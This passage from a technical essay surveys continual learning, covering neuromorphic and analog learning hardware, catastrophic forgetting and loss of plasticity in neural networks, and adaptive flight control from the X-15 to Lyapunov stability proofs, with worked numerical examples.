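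For example, a prototype with weights w = (1, 0) and a frame x = (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.8. With α = 0.1, a correct answer changes the weights to (0.998, 0.055) under the original algorithm and to (1, 0.06), which has length 1.002, under the local rule. This small error doesn't build up, because later updates pull the length back towards one. After a wrong answer, the local rule gives (0.84, −0.06). The prototype has turned away from the frame and shrunk, so it responds more weakly until correct answers restore its length.

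The learning rate α falls as a prototype accumulates correct answers, which protects established prototypes from being overwritten by a few odd frames.

However, all of this currently runs only in simulation. Because of software limitations, the deployed chip writes each prototype once and never revises it. When it misclassifies a frame, it stores that frame as another prototype. The rule then reduces to Δw = x, and since the frame already has length one, the chip doesn't need the self-normalising part of the rule.

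Storing frames this way takes about twice as many prototypes as revising them would, but it avoids a rounding problem. The chip's weights have only 8 bits, so once α is small, most changes are smaller than one step. In simulation, switching the full rule from high-precision numbers to 8 bits lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points.

### Accuracy and forgetting

OpenLORIS is a collection of videos of 121 objects in 40 categories, made for testing robot vision. In the one-shot experiment, the system learned from one 60-frame clip per category, one category after another, using each frame only once. The 25-shot experiment used 25 clips per category. Hajizada and colleagues ran each experiment with three different category orders.

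They compared CLP-SNN with the original CLP and with several other methods on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots. Replay stores 800 past frames and trains on 50 of them alongside each new one. SLDA keeps an average for each category and a shared table of how the features vary together. The costs in the table cover one prediction and one update:

| Method and hardware | One-shot accuracy | 25-shot accuracy | Time (ms) | Energy (mJ) |
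|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP-SNN, Loihi 2 | 55.4% | 90.0% | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| CLP, Orin CPU | 57.0% | 93.0% | 0.54 | 3.52 |
| CLP, Orin GPU | 57.0% | 93.0% | 1.39 | 9.15 |
| Replay, Orin GPU | 55.1% | 90.8% | 2.41 | 17.04 |
| SLDA, Orin GPU | 54.8% | 96.2% | 2.15 | 20.17 |

The one-shot scores are too close to rank because each varied by about 2.5 points between runs. With more examples, SLDA was the most accurate, 6.2 points ahead of CLP-SNN.

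Hajizada and colleagues measured forgetting as the average drop from a category's best accuracy to its final accuracy in the one-shot experiment. Plain fine-tuning, which updates the last layer on each new frame without protecting earlier learning, lost at least 55 points. CLP-SNN, Replay, SLDA and the other continual learning methods lost 11 to 16 points, and Replay forgot more than the methods based on prototypes. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because choosing among 40 categories is harder than choosing among five.

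### What the chip contributes

CLP-SNN on Loihi 2 was 7.3 times faster than Replay on the Orin's GPU and used 341 times less energy. Those ratios reflect changes in both the algorithm and the chip. Switching from Replay to CLP on the same GPU cuts energy use by a factor of about 1.9. Moving from CLP on the GPU to CLP-SNN on Loihi 2 cuts it by a further factor of 183, so nearly all of the energy saving comes with the move to Loihi 2.

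However, CLP runs faster and uses less energy on the Orin's CPU than on its GPU. Loihi 2 is only 1.6 times faster than the CPU, but it still uses 70 times less energy.

Loihi 2 does this despite performing more arithmetic, about 555,000 multiplications or equivalent operations per frame, compared with 86,000 for CLP on the Orin. Each operation takes little time and energy because it happens next to the memory that holds the weight. On the GPU, the amount of arithmetic barely affects speed, because launching the operations takes longer than performing them. The methods that Hajizada and colleagues tested differ almost a hundredfold in operations per frame, but their running times differ by at most a factor of 1.7.

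Despite the event-driven design, updating only the winning prototype saved no time, because the learning circuit reads every weight before determining which ones to change. Running that circuit once per frame instead of at each of the 20 time steps made the whole process 5.6 times faster.

In the first version of their paper, Hajizada and colleagues claimed much larger gains over the best alternative, 70 times in speed and 5,600 times in energy. The gains appear to have shrunk mainly because the revision uses a faster implementation of SLDA for comparison. SLDA needs the inverse of a 1,280 × 1,280 matrix, which the standard code recomputes from scratch for each frame in about 23 ms. The faster implementation updates the previous inverse instead, which takes about 2 ms and is equally accurate.

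### What the comparison leaves out

The network that extracts the features runs on an ordinary GPU, and the table leaves out the energy it uses. An efficient 8-bit version on the Orin uses 6.7 mJ per frame above idle, and a CLP learning step on the GPU adds 1.15 mJ. A chip that used no energy to learn would therefore save at most 15% of the energy above idle. Most of the 9.15 mJ in the table is idle energy, which a robot would use anyway to keep the feature extractor running.

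The extractor's weights also never change, so if it produces similar features for two objects under a new camera or unfamiliar lighting, storing more prototypes may not separate them.

The host computer supplies the correct labels, which it already has because OpenLORIS is a labelled data set. In a home, somebody would have to tell the robot what each object was. The timings also exclude communication between the chip and the host.

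The accuracy, time and energy figures don't all describe the same network either. Hajizada and colleagues measured time and energy on a network with room for 300 prototypes. That is enough for the one-shot experiment, which needed about 170, but their emulation of the 25-shot experiment used about 1,300. A network that size would take more than 0.33 ms and 0.05 mJ per frame.

### Learning to balance a pole

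Nesbit, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *All On-Board*, removed the host from the learning loop by putting both the learner and its simulated world on Loihi 2. The task, CartPole, is to push a cart left or right so that a pole on top of it stays upright. The chip sorts the pole's angle into 6 ranges and its speed of rotation into 12, which gives 72 situations. For each situation it stores two numbers, one for each direction, that estimate the future reward. After every push, it updates the relevant number Q:

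Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ·max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the situation, a is the push, and s′ is the situation that follows. The reward r is positive if the pole is still up and negative if it has fallen or the cart has gone out of bounds. In this method, called Q-learning, the chip multiplies the best estimate for the next situation by a discount factor γ = 0.99, adds the reward, and moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way towards the sum.

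On Loihi 2, 36% of the trained learners solved the task, compared with 62% on a laptop processor, using the best training length for each. Nesbit and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the chip's lower numerical precision and its cruder random numbers.

The claimed energy advantage of more than 1,000 times depends on leaving out idle power. With idle power included, the Loihi 2 board used 105 microjoules per update and the laptop processor used 7,024, a factor of 67. Dividing by the success rates reduces that to about 40. A laptop processor is also far more powerful than needed to update a table of 144 small numbers, and a cheap microcontroller would have been a more demanding comparison.

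The chip's speed is more impressive, at about 17,000 updates per second. Quadcopters typically adjust their controls 100 to 1,000 times per second. It is much harder to say whether a chip could learn to fly one this way, because a table with 72 situations is far too coarse to describe a drone in wind.

### Mortal computation

Nesbit and colleagues tested their learners by copying the finished tables into the standard CartPole software. This works because Loihi 2 is a digital chip, so another machine can hold exactly the same weights. Hajizada and colleagues report that the same random seed reproduces CLP-SNN's whole learning history bit for bit.

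Analog chips could save more energy but make learned weights harder to copy. They store each weight as a conductance, which is how easily current flows through a device. Applying a voltage produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet on a shared wire add up. The chip can therefore do all of a layer's multiplications and additions in one physical step, without fetching any weights. But devices vary slightly, so a weight set to 0.50 might end up as 0.53 on one chip and 0.46 on another. When a network learns on the first chip, its other weights are adjusted to suit 0.53, and those adjustments may be wrong for the second.

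Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, calls this mortal computation, because the learned knowledge dies with the hardware. In his abstract for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), he says a younger chip could learn from an older one by imitating its outputs, but calls this "a slow and painful process". *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) gives a reason to accept the loss. Large efficiency gains in hardware require using its physics directly instead of simulating a calculation digitally, and that physics always includes manufacturing differences between chips. *Mortal Computation* (2023) argues on theoretical grounds that giving up exact copies would also make the hardware cheaper to build.

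The loss is serious for anyone who has to check the system. A company with 10,000 mortal robots would have 10,000 separate models to test, and no shared checkpoint to reinstall on a robot that learned something harmful. Restoring an old checkpoint is unreliable even on the same chip, because writing a conductance is imprecise. Ulmann and colleagues add that weights may drift during operation and need periodic recalibration, so an analog network can change even when nobody is training it.

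There is good evidence that engineers need to account for each chip's flaws individually. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) finds that the most accurate way to do this is to include the chip itself in training, which means repeating the training for every chip.

Learning on the chip also needs a method that tolerates unmeasured flaws in the circuit. Ulmann and colleagues describe one called equilibrium propagation. The circuit settles once with only the input applied, and again with its outputs nudged towards the correct answer. Each weight then changes according to the difference between the squared voltages across its device in the two states. Because these voltages are measured on the real circuit, the weight changes take its flaws into account.

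Dupuis, Renaudineau and colleagues (2026), in *Local learning with imperfect analog synapses*, tested another local method, in which each layer learns from its own activity and the correct label. They simulated training on photographs of house numbers, using behaviour recorded from about 2,500 real memory devices. On one type of device, their method matched the accuracy of ordinary training (82.5% against 82.2%) with 59 times fewer programming pulses. On a more erratic type, it reached 84.9%, compared with 31.5% for ordinary training. These simulated results suggest that a suitable learning rule can cope with very unreliable weights. In earlier experiments, the same group used similar programming pulses to train classifier layers that worked on features from a pre-trained network.

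The energy argument for analog hardware is weaker for continuous learning than for running a trained network. Writing a conductance takes much more energy than reading it, and each write wears the device out slightly. A chip that updated its weights after every example would be writing constantly. Ulmann and colleagues also warn that converting signals between analog and digital form can use more energy than the analog computation.

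Recent work also suggests that these systems may not need to be so mortal, or tied to the particular hardware they run on. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) reduces the effect of device errors by transforming each layer's inputs and outputs. Without retraining, a small Llama model came within 2.7 percentage points of a version trained specifically for analog hardware, and a Phi-3 model came even closer. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) trains only small LoRA adapters to compensate for the hardware's noise.

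Hinton himself doesn't recommend mortal computation for acquiring knowledge at scale. Digital copies of a model can each learn from different data and then average their weight changes, which is much faster than having one model imitate another. He also thinks that backpropagation, the standard training method, scales much better than any learning method yet found for analog hardware.

An approximate copy may be good enough to use but still cause problems for testers. Two chips that each answer 90% of questions correctly could disagree on as many as 20% of them if they make mistakes on different questions. Testing the first chip would then give a fair idea of how often the second one fails, but not which questions it fails on.

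## Networks that forget, and networks that stop learning

A network that learns for a long time can fail in two ways, whatever hardware it runs on. One is catastrophic forgetting, and the other is loss of plasticity, in which the network becomes worse at learning anything new.

Forgetting and losing the ability to learn can each happen without the other. In the Loihi 2 comparison, plain fine-tuning lost at least 55 points on earlier categories, so it must have scored at least that high on them before. A network that keeps training on all its old material can remember everything but learn each new task less well than the last.

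Forgetting and loss of plasticity require different tests. To measure forgetting, engineers retest the network on old tasks. To measure plasticity, they train the network on a new task and compare it with a copy that starts from random weights. If the copy learns better, the original network has lost plasticity. The remedies also conflict, because most methods that protect against forgetting limit changes to the weights, and a network must change its weights to learn.

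### Replay, penalties and extra capacity

Replay mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the new training data. With replay, the small memory matrix from the section on test-time training would keep being trained on both of its pairs. In *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning for language models, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) call replay the most direct remedy for forgetting. It doesn't slow the finished model, but it needs storage and extra training, and privacy rules may forbid keeping the examples.

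Storage is a serious constraint on small devices. *Hypnos* (2026), which presents a hardware design for learning on such devices, describes a competing system that stores the activity of one of the network's layers instead of whole images. In its most accurate configuration, that system has to stream a 98.3 MB buffer from external memory at every learning step. A configuration that uses fewer resources processes examples 107 times faster than the 8-bit version of Hypnos, but is 11.4 percentage points less accurate.

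A designer can cap the buffer. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) describes a language model that turns an operator's stated intent into settings for computing resources. The buffer keeps at most m examples from each earlier stage of learning, so with m = 50 it would hold at most 950 by the twentieth stage. But the best settings for the same request change with prices and workloads, so replaying an old example could teach the model an outdated answer. Forgetting that example would then be an improvement.

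Elastic weight consolidation keeps no old examples. After a task, the software saves the weights, w*, and estimates how much each one matters. Training on the next task then minimises

L_new(w) + Σ (λ/2)·F_i·(w_i − w_i*)²

L_new is the error on the new task, and λ sets the penalty's overall strength. F_i measures how sensitive the network's answers are to the weight w_i. Formally, it is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the answers with respect to that weight, a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, stiff where F_i is large and slack where it is near zero.

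Suppose the memory matrix has learned to return 2 for the key (1, 0), with W* = (2, 0). Only the first weight affects that answer, so F = (1, 0). The new task is to return 0 for the key (0.6, 0.8), which currently gives 1.2. Ordinary training ends at (1.28, −0.96), and the first key then returns 1.28 instead of 2. The penalty keeps the first weight at 2 but lets the second move freely, so training ends at (2, −1.5), where both answers are correct.

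This no longer works if the order of the tasks is reversed. If the memory starts at (0, 0), it already returns 0 for (0.6, 0.8). Both weights affect that answer, so F = (0.36, 0.64). The memory must then learn to return 2 for (1, 0). With λ = 1, training ends at (1.47, 0), so the new key returns 1.47 and the old one returns 0.88. The weights (2, −1.5) would still give both correct answers, but reaching them requires changing the second weight to offset the change in the first, and the penalty applies to each weight separately. Raising λ to 10 reduces the old key's error to 0.26, but the new key then returns only 0.43.

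The method stores two extra numbers for every protected weight, or 32 GB for a model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each. The network also becomes less flexible with every finished task, because each one adds springs. The method makes most sense where data can't be shared. Jazdi and Weyrich (2020) use it for fault prediction in industry, where restrictions prevent companies from pooling their data centrally. A factory can pass on weights and sensitivity values without sharing its sensor records.

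Adding capacity avoids interference more completely. The designer freezes the existing weights and gives each new task its own module, such as a LoRA adapter. The model keeps its old abilities as long as the software picks the right module. But the model grows with every task, and what it learns in one module does little to help the others. In Chen and Sun's survey, these methods have the best balance of resource use and retention for fine-tuning, while replay remains competitive for continued pre-training on large text collections. Their chart of this balance is qualitative, so it is closer to informed opinion than to measurement.

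### Why reinforcement learning seems to forget less

Much recent work on forgetting in language models compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained language models and robot control models on new tasks. Reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning when both reached similar performance on the new task. In their analysis, the amount of forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's answers on the new task from the original model's answers. They measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p/q), where p is the new model's probability of an answer and q is the original model's.

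For example, suppose a model gives a correct answer in one wording 30% of the time, a correct answer in a second wording 10% of the time, and a wrong answer 60% of the time. The smallest change that removes the error keeps the two correct wordings in the same proportion, at 75% and 25%, with a KL divergence of 0.92 from the original model. If a teacher's examples always use the second wording, supervised fine-tuning pushes that wording towards 100%. At 100%, the error is also gone, but the divergence is 2.30. Reinforcement learning tends towards the smaller change because it starts from correct answers the model already gives.

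*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports the same advantage for reinforcement learning across several tasks and models, and attributes it to on-policy data, meaning answers the model itself generates during training. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers a theory that correct examples can still do damage because fitting a teacher's style can shift the boundary between one meaning and another. The proof covers only a simple linear model that answers with a single token, so it offers an intuition about large networks but no guarantee.

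KL divergence probably isn't the whole explanation. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, examined the internal circuits of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model while it learned to answer science questions. Reinforcement learning preserved more of its original circuits, but KL divergence did not fully predict forgetting. Reinforcement learning also adapted to the new task more slowly, so some of its advantage could disappear if a developer needs the new skill quickly.

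The more basic limitation is that a model can't find a fact by trial and error if it never produces that fact. For this reason, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, combine reinforcement learning with supervised examples, which they use only on difficult problems. Supervised training can erase skills that the model gained through reinforcement learning, so they freeze the weights that matter most for those skills. This is stricter than elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to important weights but still allows them.

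Context may also help reduce forgetting. In *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a talk at the machine learning conference ICML, Chan suggests that a model that can infer the current task from its context can make more targeted weight updates. In the memory matrix, this would mean giving the two tasks keys that overlap less.

### Two thousand pairs of images

None of these remedies ensures that a network can keep learning. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested that ability directly in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, using sequences of tasks far longer than those in most experiments on forgetting.

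The first experiment used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its 1,000 categories can form about half a million pairs, and each pair made one task, such as telling cats from houses. The network trained on 1,200 small images 250 times over and was then tested on 200 others before moving on to the next pair. The weights of its two output units were reset for each task, but all its other weights carried over. The tasks didn't become harder on average, so a lasting fall in accuracy means the network had become worse at learning.

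Early on, the networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy had fallen to about that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can only add up weighted pixel values. Depending on the step size, the networks ended slightly above that level or below it. Nobody retested them on old pairs, so forgetting can't explain the fall.

The second experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. An 18-layer network started with five categories and received five more at a time, training on all the categories so far after each addition. Distinguishing more categories is harder, so Dohare and colleagues compared the network's accuracy at each stage with that of a network trained from scratch on the same images. The incrementally trained network did better at first because its earlier training helped. After 40 categories its accuracy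 began to fall relative to the fresh network's, and with all 100 it was 5% lower.

In the third experiment, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk by reinforcement learning. The friction of the floor changed every 2 million time steps, so the ant had to adjust its gait. A standard algorithm, PPO, did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even with constant friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every attempt. The ant's own behaviour kept changing the data it learned from, and this was apparently enough to cause the collapse.

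### What goes wrong inside the network

An experienced network and a new one run the same learning algorithm, so the difference in how well they learn must come from their weights. Dohare and colleagues examined this in a test that needed less computation, with up to 800 tasks. Each task used 60,000 images of handwritten digits with their pixels scrambled in a new way. As accuracy fell, three symptoms appeared in the networks.

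Some units became inactive. A common type of unit outputs its total input when that is positive and zero otherwise. If the total is negative for every example, the unit always outputs zero and the gradient through it is also zero, so its incoming weights stop changing. At one step size, up to a quarter of the units had died in this way after 800 tasks. A dead unit in the first layer of this network could never recover, even when the pixels were scrambled again, because the pixel values were never negative.

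The weights also grew, which can slow learning by making the error far more sensitive to weight changes in some directions than in others. Suppose the error is ½(100a² + b²), where a and b are weights. Gradient descent becomes unstable in a if the step size exceeds 0.02, but a step size of 0.02 or less removes at most 2% of b per update.

Meanwhile, units became redundant. Dohare and colleagues measured this with the effective rank, roughly the number of independent patterns in a layer's activity. They convert the patterns' strengths to shares of the total, compute the entropy of the shares and take its exponential. Four equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 4. If one pattern has 97% of the total and three others have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, so the network starts the next task with little variety to build on.

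These three symptoms correlate with the loss of plasticity but don't fully explain it. Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches units off during training, reduced plasticity even though none of the symptoms was noticeably worse than in ordinary training, so that reduction must have another cause.

### How continual backpropagation recycles units

The remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, continual backpropagation, makes the usual gradient update and then occasionally replaces a hidden unit that contributes little. It scores each unit by its utility, a running average:

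u ← 0.99·u + 0.01·|h|·Σ|w_out|

Here h is the unit's output and w_out are its outgoing weights. If a unit outputs 0.5 through weights of 0.2 and −0.4, its current contribution is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If it then dies, its utility halves about every 69 updates. After each gradient update, the algorithm does the following in every hidden layer:

1. It adds one to the age of every unit and updates the utilities.
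2. It picks out the mature units, those older than a set number of updates.
3. It multiplies the number of mature units by a small replacement rate and adds the result to a counter.
4. When the counter passes one, it replaces the mature unit with the lowest utility and subtracts one from the counter.

The new unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so at first it adds nothing to the network's output. The output changes only through the loss of the old unit's small contribution. Gradient descent can then raise the outgoing weights if the new unit is useful. Because the new unit starts with a utility of zero, the algorithm would immediately select it for replacement if there were no age threshold.

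The algorithm replaces units slowly. For CIFAR-100 the replacement rate was 0.00001, so in the last hidden layer, which had 512 units, it replaced one about every 200 updates. The threshold was 1,000 updates. With this method the network showed no loss of plasticity and finished with 76.13% accuracy on all 100 categories. On the image pairs, it outperformed every other method tested. The ant kept improving throughout 50 million steps with constant friction, though this also required a slight penalty on large weights.

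The utility score effectively covers about the last hundred updates, so a unit that detects a rare but important fault will score low between faults, and the algorithm may replace it. These experiments were unlikely to expose this weakness. In the CIFAR-100 test, every category kept appearing, so useful units were rarely idle for long. A network monitoring a factory or an aircraft might instead need to keep units that are rarely active. Continual backpropagation protects the ability to learn, but an engineer who also wants the network to remember rare old cases would have to combine it with something like replay.

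### Simpler remedies, and doubts about large models

Simply discouraging large weights worked surprisingly well in some experiments. L2 regularisation pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update. It kept the network on the image pairs improving for at least 5,000 tasks. On the scrambled digits it only partly solved the problem, because units kept dying, and in the ant experiment it held the weights so low that the network couldn't settle on a good way of walking. Shrink and Perturb also adds a little random noise to the weights. With the right amount of noise, it almost eliminated the loss of learning ability on the digits.

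Dohare and colleagues conclude that sustained learning requires a random component. Their results on the image pairs don't quite support this, because L2 regularisation adds no randomness and kept the network plastic for as long as they tested it. The CIFAR-100 results are better evidence, because the standard system lost plasticity even with L2 regularisation.

It is less clear how much of this applies to large pre-trained models. The networks in these experiments were small and started from random weights, while a pre-trained language model starts with broad abilities. Dohare and colleagues say they could not study language models systematically because a single training run costs millions of dollars. On the scrambled digits, plasticity loss was worst in the smallest networks, but networks with 10,000 units per layer had still lost some plasticity after 150 tasks. Dohare and colleagues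 also say that plasticity loss may not occur over a small number of tasks.

A company that fine-tunes a language model five times therefore has little reason to worry on this evidence. Cursor's Composer is a more interesting case because its five-hour cycle allows about 1,750 updates a year. But each cycle brings more programming work, which is a much gentler change than scrambling every pixel. Most developers of language models use some form of the optimiser Adam, which is one reason for concern. With Adam's default settings, the network lost plasticity catastrophically on the digits, and about 60% of its units died. But those developers also commonly shrink weights during training, which should help. I expect some loss of plasticity in a large model that learns for years, but these experiments don't show when it would begin.

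### Twenty-five products at Bosch

Forgetting is a practical problem in predictive maintenance, where a model uses sensor data to predict when a machine will need attention. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied records from the engineering company Bosch that covered 25 product configurations over five years. New configurations kept entering production while older ones stayed in use, so the model had to learn the new ones without getting worse on the older ones. The machines produced so much data that keeping all of it and repeatedly retraining was often infeasible.

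Feuerriegel combined continual learning with robust optimisation, which makes decisions that still work reasonably well when predictions are wrong. The baselines included plain fine-tuning, online learning, a separate model for each configuration, and domain adaptation, which adjusts a model to data from a new setting. Compared with these baselines, continual learning gave better predictions and reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40%.

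The separate models are the most informative baseline because they can't forget. If continual learning beat them too, its advantage probably came partly from applying what it learned from one configuration to the others. Some of the reduction may also have come from the robust optimisation. The indicators are calculated from historical records, so they don't measure money actually saved in a factory.

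The named baselines don't include retraining on all the old and new data. The study is therefore good evidence for continual learning in factories that can't keep their data, but it doesn't show whether continual learning or retraining is the better choice for a factory that can.

### When to start again from scratch

Training a new network on all the data deals with both problems. The old examples prevent forgetting, and the fresh random weights restore plasticity. According to Dohare and colleagues, this is the most common way to incorporate a substantial amount of new data.

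The main drawback of retraining on all past data is repetition. Suppose a factory receives 25 equally large batches of data, one per product, and retrains its model on all the data so far after each batch. It will process 1 + 2 + … + 25 = 325 batches, 13 times as many as if it had trained on each batch once. If it retrains only after every fifth product, the total falls to 75. The operator of the resource-management model rejects retraining on all past data "at every update" as too expensive, but that objection doesn't rule out doing it occasionally.

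Continuing from old weights doesn't always save computation either. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the experienced network and the fresh one both trained for 200 passes through the data at each stage. Beyond about 40 categories, the experienced network was less accurate than the fresh one when trained with the standard method. A developer who continues from old weights normally hopes to stop sooner, but the computation saved has to be enough to justify the lower accuracy.

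Retraining from scratch is the better choice when the developer still has the data and is allowed to use it, a training run takes little computing, and the world changes little before the next run finishes. A model that predicts machine failures from a few gigabytes of records, and that a company can retrain overnight, usually meets all three conditions. Retraining also lets the developer fully remove the influence of bad data. If a faulty sensor corrupted last March's records, the developer can delete them and train a new model without them, whereas in a network that has been learning since March, their influence is spread through the weights.

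The developer still has to test each fresh network because it may match its predecessor's accuracy but fail on different cases, as a second analog chip may.

Retraining is not an option when the data is gone, when the model is so large that each run costs millions, or when the next run would come too late. It can also be combined with small updates between runs, as in the cross-domain recommender, which is retrained daily. If each daily run starts from fresh weights and clean data, damage from those updates can't build up for more than a day.

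## Adaptive flight control: proving stability while parameters change

An aircraft that loses part of its tail needs a different controller within seconds, so overnight retraining can't help. Engineers have worked on controllers that adjust themselves in flight since the 1950s, long before they used neural networks to do it. Most of these controllers change only a few numbers, so engineers can prove properties of them that nobody can prove of a language model that keeps updating its weights.

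### Why aircraft designers wanted controllers that adjust

An automatic flight controller compares the aircraft's motion with the pilot's command and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. The gain, which sets how far a surface moves for a given difference, corresponds to a weight in a neural network. The aircraft's speed, attitude and rotation make up the state.

The right gain depends on dynamic pressure, which increases with the air's density and the aircraft's speed, because the force on a control surface grows with it. Suppose one degree of tail deflection has ten times as much effect at low altitude as in the thin air higher up. A gain that suits the thin air will then overcorrect tenfold at low altitude, where the aircraft may oscillate, while a gain that suits low altitude will be ten times too weak higher up.

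The X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968, was an extreme case. It dropped from under the wing of a B-52 bomber, climbed as high as 108 km and glided back to land. In flight, the dynamic pressure ranged from almost zero to about 90,000 newtons per square metre.

Engineers usually deal with this by preparing a table of gains in advance, and the controller uses air measurements to choose from it. That requires reliable measurements and good knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the "self-adaptive" controller was meant to work without either.

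### How the X-15 adjusted its gain

Only the third of the three X-15s had the adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96. It raised its gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, at the edge of instability. A circuit measured the oscillation in a narrow band of frequencies and compared it with a preset limit. The controller raised the gain when the oscillation was below the limit and lowered it when the oscillation was above. Denser air made the control surfaces more effective, so the oscillation grew and the controller lowered the gain without measuring the air itself.

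The system flew 65 times. In most phases of flight, pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain controllers in the other two aircraft. It was better during re-entry, because its high gain damped the aircraft's swings before the air thickened. It also compensated for failed electronic components so well that pilots generally didn't notice the failures.

The method relied on detecting an oscillation whenever the gain was too high. Slack in the mechanical linkages could hide this oscillation, because small movements never reached the control surfaces. The gain then drifted above its critical value until a disturbance took up the slack. Large commands could also saturate the electronics and hide the oscillation, so the gain rose when it should have fallen.

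The control surfaces could move at only about 26 degrees per second. If the controller commanded a faster rate, they lagged behind and the damping weakened. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so a large pitch command could leave no capacity to control roll. NASA describes two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll for this reason.

### The accident of November 1967

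On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the third X-15 on a mission to about 250,000 feet. According to *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr), the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc one minute after launch and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The experiment had flown before at lower altitudes, and engineers had assumed it would be safe higher up. They didn't know that the commercial motor contained a high-voltage component (NASA, 2015).

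During the disturbance Adams had no reliable control, and the aircraft slowly drifted to the right. One of his main instruments had two modes but did not show which was active, and he appears to have read it as if it were in the other mode. He switched to manual control of the thrusters but left the adaptive controller on. At 10:34:01 he reported that he was in a spin.

The aircraft came out of the spin 29 seconds later, upside down and diving. After another seven seconds the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

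Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from this oscillation, and think that switching off the MH-96 would probably have prevented it. The controller didn't start the accident, but it removed what may have been Adams's last chance to survive. Barshi and colleagues don't treat it as the only cause. They judge that an early abort would very likely have saved the flight, but ground control kept telling Adams that he looked good despite seeing clear signs of malfunction.

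Engineers already knew about the limit cycle and considered it harmless on its own. In the later investigation, investigators studied it with describing functions, a technique from the early twentieth century. The analyst feeds a sine wave of a chosen size into a nonlinear part, such as a rate-limited actuator, and approximates the part by how much it shrinks and delays the wave. The analyst can then look for a size at which the oscillation sustains itself around the loop. Jeb Orr, who worked on the investigation, told NASA that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed this case.

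### Verifying the rule instead of the gain

Engineers normally verify a controller by fixing its gain and showing that the aircraft is stable at that gain. With an adaptive controller they don't know what the gain will be, so they try to prove that the rule for changing it keeps the aircraft stable.

Take an aircraft with a single state x, the error in its rotation, which follows

dx/dt = ax + u

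Here u is the controller's action and a is an unknown constant. If a is positive, any error grows unless the controller intervenes. The controller and its learning rule are

u = −kx

dk/dt = gx²

The gain k rises whenever there is an error, at a speed set by g. Substituting u gives dx/dt = (a − k)x, so any fixed gain above a would make the error decay to zero, but a is unknown.

Let k* = a + m, where m is any positive number. The controller never uses k*, which appears only in the proof. Now define

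V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2g)

V is never negative, and it is zero only when the error is zero and the gain equals k*. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = x·dx/dt + (k − k*)/g · dk/dt

= (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x²

= (a − k*)x² = −mx²

The changing gain k cancels out. V can never increase, so neither x nor k can grow without limit. The total of mx² over all time can't exceed the starting value of V, and since x can't change abruptly, it must approach zero. V is called a Lyapunov function, after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov.

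If a = 1, g = 1 and k starts at 0, (k − 1)² + x² stays constant, so x and k move along an arc of a circle. If x starts at 1, the constant is 2. The error grows to 1.41 because k is still too small, then shrinks to zero as k approaches 1 + √2 = 2.41. If x starts at 2, the constant is 5 and k approaches 3.24.

Both runs are stable, but their final gains differ, and neither gain is an estimate of a. Each depends on the history of the error in its run. If a gust later pushes the error back to 1 in the first run, k ends at 2.73, and after a total of 100 such gusts, k is 11.10. So two identical aircraft that have flown through different weather will have different controller gains. The stability proof covers both aircraft, but an engineer couldn't learn one aircraft's gain by testing the other.

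A guarantee of stability doesn't prevent the error from growing large before it dies away. If a = 10 and the error again starts at 1, it peaks at about 10, which might be enough to break the aircraft. Raising g to 100 cuts the peak to 1.41, but this faster learning makes another problem worse.

### When the gain never stops rising

The proof assumes that nothing disturbs the aircraft. Suppose that a steady crosswind, or a slightly bent wing, adds a constant d:

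dx/dt = (a − k)x + d

With a = 1, the error now settles near d/(k − 1) instead of zero. The rule keeps raising the gain because some error always remains:

dk/dt ≈ gd²/(k − 1)²

(k − 1)³ ≈ 3gd²t

so k − 1 grows roughly as the cube root of 3gd²t. With d = 1 and g = 1, it reaches about 6.7 after 100 time units and 14.4 after 1,000, and it never stops.

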